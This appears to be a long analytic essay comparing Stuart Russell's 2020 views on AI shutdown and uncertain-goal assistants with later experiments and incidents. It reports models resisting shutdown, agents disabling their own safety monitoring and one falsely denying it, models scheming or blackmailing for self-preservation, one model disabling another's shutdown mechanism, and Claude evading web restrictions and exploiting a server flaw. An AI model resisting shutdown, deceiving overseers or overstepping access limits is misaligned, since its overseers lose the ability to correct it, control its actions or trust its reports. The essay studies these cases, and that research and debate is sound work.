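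Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the instructions were ambiguous, since the user had asked for two incompatible things. Their *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar but stricter test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied 7% of the time at first and 84% of the time after a warning that it should allow shutdown. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority over the mathematics, and how to carry it out, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. It still did so when they told it that a newer model would replace it. In many of the failures, its written reasoning had included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

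This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the models were afraid to die, but it doesn't contradict Russell, who said in 2020 that survival would matter only as a means to the objective. The researchers found what he described, a model trying to finish its task. A reader made much the same objection below their article. The experiment does count against the idea that these models have *fixed* objectives, since one clear sentence was enough to change their priorities.

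In a much larger test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) inserted shutdown requests into three sets of recordings of agents doing software work and asked seven models to continue from there. In each of the 63,000 tests, the model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorized operator. Models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests on the three sets. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the small open model Qwen 3.8 27B on one set. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never exceeded 0.3%.

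The models' stated reasons for resisting mostly concerned the task or doubts about whether the request was genuine. Kimi K3, warned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, wrote: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Models resisted least when the request explained that the task had been cancelled. The coffee argument predicts this, since a model with no task left to finish has no task-related reason to resist. But the stated reasons may not be the real ones, and the models were responding to recordings rather than doing the work.

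In one set of tests without the signature check, Fable 5 failed to comply 23% of the time. Some of that may be sensible caution. Fable 5 obeyed only one of 32 fake shutdown requests that the researchers hid in files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. The results don't show that resistance grows with capability, although Russell's argument might lead one to expect it. The strongest models were among the most obedient, perhaps because their developers had trained them to be.

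Monitoring, like shutdown, is a way of keeping control of AI. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) covers two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior could be benign over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. These appear to have been real incidents rather than staged tests, which makes them more worrying than a rate measured in an experiment, but two cases aren't enough to establish why the agents did it.

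### From logic to instinct

Russell told Carroll that "there's no instinct" for survival in a machine, and that it would want to stay alive only because its objective required it. He described a different motive at the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in New Delhi in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026) reports his view that the survival instinct AI systems learn from humans would give them a reason to act pre-emptively against people if they faced a general threat.

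This extends the argument Russell gave the Senate in 2023, that a network trained to imitate people may acquire their goals. In a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he reasoned that the simplest way to imitate something with goals may be to have similar goals. He also said that large language models do not optimize a fixed objective, which effectively concedes that the 2020 argument doesn't cover them as it stands. The older explanation still has supporters, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes his warning that a machine might develop subgoals that lead it to get rid of people.

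The two explanations predict different behaviour. If a model seeks survival only as a means to complete its task, it should stop resisting shutdown once the task is finished or cancelled, and resist more when the task seems more important. If it has copied a survival instinct, it should sometimes resist even with nothing left to do, and react more strongly to a threat to itself than to an ordinary interruption.

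The 2020 explanation does better on those tests. In the Google DeepMind experiment, all three models accepted shutdown every time if it came after the task, and the prospect of being replaced made no difference. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes another Google DeepMind study, of earlier experiments in which models schemed or used blackmail to save themselves. When the researchers removed wording that stressed how important the goal was, this behaviour almost disappeared.

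The best evidence for imitation comes from a study by Dawn Song of Berkeley and colleagues, which Kahn also describes. They gave seven models tasks that, if done faithfully, would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven sometimes protected the other model, and Gemini 3 Flash disabled the other model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had worked well together. Protecting the other model didn't help with the assigned task, so the coffee argument can't easily explain it. People protect their friends, and a network could have learned that from human writing. But Song said her team did not know the cause, and the models may have been playing a role or applying their safety training too broadly.

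Other results fit both explanations. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) found that models made more risky choices both when a prompt stressed the task and when it stressed the model's own value. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on arguments for their continued operation, then tested them in 36 new situations, such as shutdown and replacement. The models produced arguments for their own survival in these situations too. So a model can learn self-preservation by imitation, at least from text chosen to teach it, but this doesn't show whether ordinary human writing has the same effect.

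*Existential Indifference* describes a role-swap test that could help. A model judges whether a newer system should replace an older one, first as the older system and then as the newer. If it exaggerates the harms of replacement only when it is the one being replaced, an unfinished task can't be the whole reason. For a better test, developers could train two models that are identical except that one sees no text about people trying to survive, then compare them before and after reinforcement learning. A difference before reinforcement learning would favour Russell's new explanation, while resistance that began in both models only afterwards would favour the old one. Palisade's researchers suspected that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding was the cause, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026).

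"Is picking up" is stronger than the current evidence allows. Imitation may also be less dangerous than Russell thinks. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that a system trained to imitate humans could cause extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a faithful imitator probably wouldn't either. This is reassuring about pure imitators, but today's leading models have also been trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

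### Was there no risk in 2020?

Russell told Carroll that the AI of the time posed no risk to humanity "in the existential sense". This was surely right, since those systems were narrow and even GPT-3 could only produce text. His tone had changed by February 2026, when he said that the race between AI companies risked wiping out humanity, according to NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026). That warning concerns what the companies are trying to build, so it doesn't contradict his claim about the systems of 2020.

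Catastrophic harm from a misaligned AI model is harder to rule out now than in 2020, when nobody needed a formal review to do so. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of such harm from its models was low. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

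### Social media algorithms

Russell thought the very simple AI algorithms that choose what billions of people see on social media were already doing serious harm. He argued in part that these systems maximize the wrong thing, and there is decent evidence for that. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm picked for users with the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose.

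Serious harm is harder to show. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarization did not change significantly. The experiment is the closest in time to Russell's claim and gives it little support.

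Later studies of X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostile political content 1,256 users saw over ten days in 2024 (*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, 2025). Seeing less of it warmed users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that seven weeks of the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions in a conservative direction (*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, 2026). Switching the algorithm off did not move those opinions back, apparently because users kept following accounts it had shown them.

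That last result may help explain why Guess and colleagues found so little, since their users had already spent years with the algorithm. Small effects could also add up across billions of people. But a trial that changes some users' feeds for a few weeks can't measure the algorithms' effect on a whole society, so Russell's claim of serious harm remains plausible but unproven.

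## Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences and which knows that it does not know what they are. By preferences he means people's rankings of the ways the future could go. On Mindscape he said that such a machine would ask permission, follow instructions and let people switch it off, and that nobody would have to program these behaviours in. Given the carbon dioxide task, it might not know whether people want to stay alive, so it would describe its plan and ask. If they objected, it would learn something about their preferences and change the plan.

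### Why an unsure machine would defer

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, worked out the reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; announce the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the person, and being off is worth zero. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know U.

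If the robot acts at once, its expected payoff is E[U], the average of the possible values of U weighted by their probabilities. Switching itself off gives zero, so the best it can do alone is the larger of the two, max(E[U], 0). Suppose instead that it waits, and the person blocks the action whenever U is negative. The robot then gets U in the good cases and zero in the bad ones, which averages E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), and it is strictly more if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

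Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −30. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 6 = 2, but waiting raises it to 8 because the person stops the action in the bad case.

But people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly in a fraction e of cases, waiting is worth 8 − 14e, because the person blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones. Waiting is then better than acting only if e is below 3/7, or about 43%. If the robot becomes 98% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.2 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.4e, so waiting is better only if the person errs less than about 6% of the time. If the robot is completely certain, it will defer only to someone who never errs.

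A robot should sometimes refuse to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also point out that making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem, since a robot with no idea what people want is useless. They assumed a particular pattern of human error, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended their result to any pattern of error and any beliefs the robot might have.

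### Whether it would stop deferring

As the robot learns, it has less reason to defer. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference. He and Russell argued about it in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Yudkowsky says that instead of deferring, the robot could prevent its shutdown, keep studying people until it has little left to learn, and then act on its conclusions.

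In the 80% example, suppose the robot could learn U exactly by some other means, such as reading the person's emails. Disabling the switch, learning U and then acting only if it is positive would be worth 8, compared with 6.6 for deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch while it is still unsure. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision, a limitation they had acknowledged in their conclusion.

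Carroll asked whether such machines would "grow old and crotchety". Russell said that a machine that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability becomes certain only when it is right, so it would stop asking only when it already knew the answer, like P. G. Wodehouse's butler Jeeves. He also doubted that a machine would ever get that far. No book on human needs records what colour people want the sky to be, because nobody has ever changed it. Russell didn't even know whether he would like durian, a fruit that some people love and others can't bear to be near, because he had never tried it.

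His answer holds only if the machine started out treating people's true preferences as possible, which he admitted was "a tall order". For example, a machine might consider only two theories of a coin, that it lands heads 70% of the time or that it lands heads 90% of the time. If the coin is fair, the machine will become almost certain of 70% after enough tosses. It will be wrong despite reasoning correctly, because it never considered that the coin might be fair.

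In the 2022 exchange, Russell replied that the machine in Yudkowsky's scenario could be sure of something terrible only if its designers had ruled out everything else. If a small design mistake left the machine's preferences 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would stop deferring once further evidence wasn't worth collecting, even if it was still uncertain. He also thought that any learning rule people currently know how to write would lead to values far from human ones.

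Suppose the robot is 98% sure its action is good and ignores a person who errs 10% of the time. If its confidence is justified, acting is worth 9.2, slightly more than the 8.8 or so from deferring. But if the true chance is still 80%, which the robot can't distinguish from the first case, acting is worth 2 and deferring would have been worth 6.6.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a similar problem caused by an ordinary programming mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an early name for assistance games, the formal model behind Russell's proposal. In Carey's game, there is a 10% chance that a plus sign in the machine's reward function should be a minus. In half of those cases, the machine expects +54 from an action that is actually worth −50, and it ignores an order to shut down. This reduces the person's average payoff by 2.5, more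 than the best possible gain of 2. If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the person can have a net gain of 0.9, but the loss returns if the machine can avoid reaching the point where the order applies.

Russell's reply to Yudkowsky is mathematically correct. But people want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake, which could be in the machine's starting assumptions. Carey therefore argued for a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified piece of software rather than on all of the machine's beliefs.

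*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), also co-written by Russell, identifies a further gap. It drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In its main example, someone wants an assistant to delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely.

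| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. This assumes that the assistant can't tell the person which code it has. Giving the person more information can even make the assistant defer less.

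The assistant's independence benefits the person here, so it is hardly a rebellion. But the theory guarantees deference only when the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows, and Russell worries mainly about machines that know far more than people do.

### Beyond "tiny little worlds"

When Carroll asked whether anyone had run such machines, Russell described small grids in which a simulated human shows a simulated robot where the pit is, or the robot comes over to ask a yes-or-no question. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell again co-authored, describes a much larger experiment in which an assistant learned to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which house they wanted. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

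The assistant extends AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. One part of its network predicts what the finished house will look like, another predicts what the person will do next, and during training the system uses both predictions to search through possible moves. A standard reinforcement learning method had failed at this task because it lost points for wrong guesses early in training and so learned to build almost nothing.

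With a simulated player, the new assistant built about 26% of the house and saved the player around 65 of 245 actions. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3% and saved four or five actions. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. If a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the new assistant often removed the rest.

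This is good evidence that the method can work outside toy problems and that such an assistant accepts correction. But the researchers did not test whether it would let people switch it off, and people's wishes for a house plan are far simpler than their wishes for the future. They also had to build a realistic model of how people play, and it would be much harder to model how people behave in the rest of life.

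Most assistance games are still too hard to solve exactly. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) found a special class that a computer can solve quickly, and tried their method on a small block-building task. They also showed that a robot can be unsure of the goal and still be impossible to correct. Suppose the robot believes the person wants one of two shapes. Putting a block on the side is the only good move for the first shape, but one of two equally good moves for the second, so seeing that move doubles the robot's odds on the first. If the robot initially thought the second shape was more than twice as likely, doubling isn't enough, and it builds the second shape whatever the person does, even if they want the first. They solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses moves partly to send it a message.

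Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) applied assistance games to language models in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their program has a language model list what a user might mean and weight each possibility by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the answers to a possible question, estimates how much an answer would improve its next action, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the bother to the user. On household tasks with simulated users, it reached a preference satisfaction rate of 56–59%, against 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they reasoned harder.

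The researchers added this procedure to existing models without retraining them, so it should be easy to adopt. But if the model's list leaves out what the user wants, the program has the same problem as the machine with the coin.

Developers mostly train language models differently, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. As in Russell's proposal, the system learns what people like from their judgments, but it then usually optimizes the learned score as if it were correct. Developers often limit how far this training can move the model, which partly protects against errors in the score but doesn't encourage the model to ask questions. Laidlaw and colleagues add that people usually rate single replies, and a clarifying question rarely looks like the best reply. They suggest training a language model over whole conversations with a simulated user whose task it doesn't know, while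 another language model judges whether it completed the task. The judge's verdict would still be a score that a model might learn to exploit.

### How often agents ask

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested how often agents that operate a computer for simulated users ask clarifying questions. On information tasks, where users most often leave requirements out, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. On action tasks, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review things first, but in only 16% when the user told them to go ahead. Much of this asking looks more like following instructions than being unsure. Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated.

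More questions would not necessarily help. On the same task, four models did better in runs where they asked a question than in runs where they didn't, and five did worse. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that a question about the goal of a long task loses nearly all its value once the agent is 10% of the way through, while a question about missing inputs stays useful until about halfway. People also have limited attention, especially if they run several agents at once, a problem that *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies. The off-switch game assumes that interrupting the person has no downside. In the example with 98% confidence, even someone who never errs adds only 0.6 to the value of the action, so the robot should not ask if the downside of interrupting is greater than that.

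An agent that meets a barrier and goes round it is more worrying. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, describes how Claude got round restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

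The kind of machine Russell proposed would treat a paywall or a blocked tool as evidence that somebody didn't want it to continue. In the examples in Anthropic's report, Claude mostly treated the restriction as part of the problem to solve. The report gives no rate, so it doesn't show how common this is, but these agents did not defer as reliably as Russell hoped.

### Preferences that change

Russell told Carroll that the hardest conceptual part of his programme was the gap between an idealized person with stable, consistent preferences and actual people. He didn't know which preference a machine should satisfy when someone wants one thing for tomorrow but will want another when tomorrow comes. Circular preferences worried him less. If someone's preferences among kinds of pizza go round in a circle, no machine can satisfy them, but it can at least make sure the person gets a pizza.

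A machine might also change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Suppose someone wants to learn the piano. The machine could spend years helping, or it could persuade them within a week that they would rather watch videos. If it considers only how well the person's final preferences are met, it will choose persuasion. Judging every plan by the person's initial preferences would prevent this, but a machine that started helping someone as a teenager would then have to follow their teenage wishes for the rest of their life.

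Progress since 2020 has done little to address changing preferences. The off-switch game fixes the human's utility, U, before play begins, and the Minecraft player wants the same house throughout. A method that assumes fixed preferences can't distinguish between serving people and persuading them to want something else. The problem has become more practical because chatbots talk to the people whose preferences they are supposed to serve, and OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o showed that training on users' approval can go wrong.

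### Proofs and persuasion

Carroll asked what would stop a very intelligent machine from rewriting its own motives. Russell proposed using mathematical proof. Computer scientists can already prove that a program meets its specification. They can also prove some things about programs that learn, such as that their performance will very probably come within a small margin of the target. Russell wanted to prove that a whole system will follow his principles no matter how good its learning components become.

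The one serious difficulty he saw was that the software might persuade a human to overwrite its basic rules, even if it provably could never do so itself. He compared this to a side channel in computer security, where an attacker bypasses the encryption by bouncing a laser off the office window to work out what someone is typing.

A proof can show that an ordinary program will never crash with a memory error, whatever input it receives. But such proofs have traditionally taken a great deal of expert work. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years.

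Nobody has published a comparable proof about the behaviour of a large trained model. Researchers have proved narrow properties of small networks, for example that tiny changes to an image will not change the label. Unlike a memory error, "persuading someone to alter the machine" has no exact definition, and a proof would also need a mathematical description of how people respond to arguments. Proofs can help with the software around a model, such as the code that shuts it down, but the difficulty Russell identified is about the same as it was in 2020.

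### Uncertain goals and a shutdown code

In October 2026, after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, Russell told The Information, "I think it's about time". The interview's headline was that aligning AI with human goals might be impossible. That does not necessarily mean he has given up, because he always proposed a machine that does not know exactly what people want.

He repeated the proposal to the Estonian broadcaster ERR the following month. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), an English summary of the interview, he said AI systems should remain uncertain about their goals and, when they lack information, put humanity's interests above those of an individual user. The second recommendation goes beyond the simple game he described to Carroll, which had one person and one machine.

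He also said AI agents need a universal shutdown mechanism. It would be hard to build, and would need a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or erase by copying itself. In 2020 he thought that machines designed his way would need no special rules for shutdown.

The two ideas are compatible if they apply to different machines. Uncertainty about goals can lead a machine to let people stop it, but only if its developers adopt the design and implement it correctly. Most agents that companies sell today are trained differently. A shutdown code would be for those agents, or for a machine of Russell's design that had gone wrong. Carey recommended something similar in 2017.

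But Russell's own objection to off switches, that a capable machine will have anticipated them, also applies to the code. A model can disobey a shutdown order even when cryptography proves the order is genuine. In the ShutdownMod tests, models sometimes kept working even though they could check a digital signature on the order. To enforce the order, the mechanism would have to be outside the model, perhaps in the chips that run it, and the model would have to be unable to move to other chips. Russell accounts for this in his condition about copying, but he has not explained how anyone would meet it.
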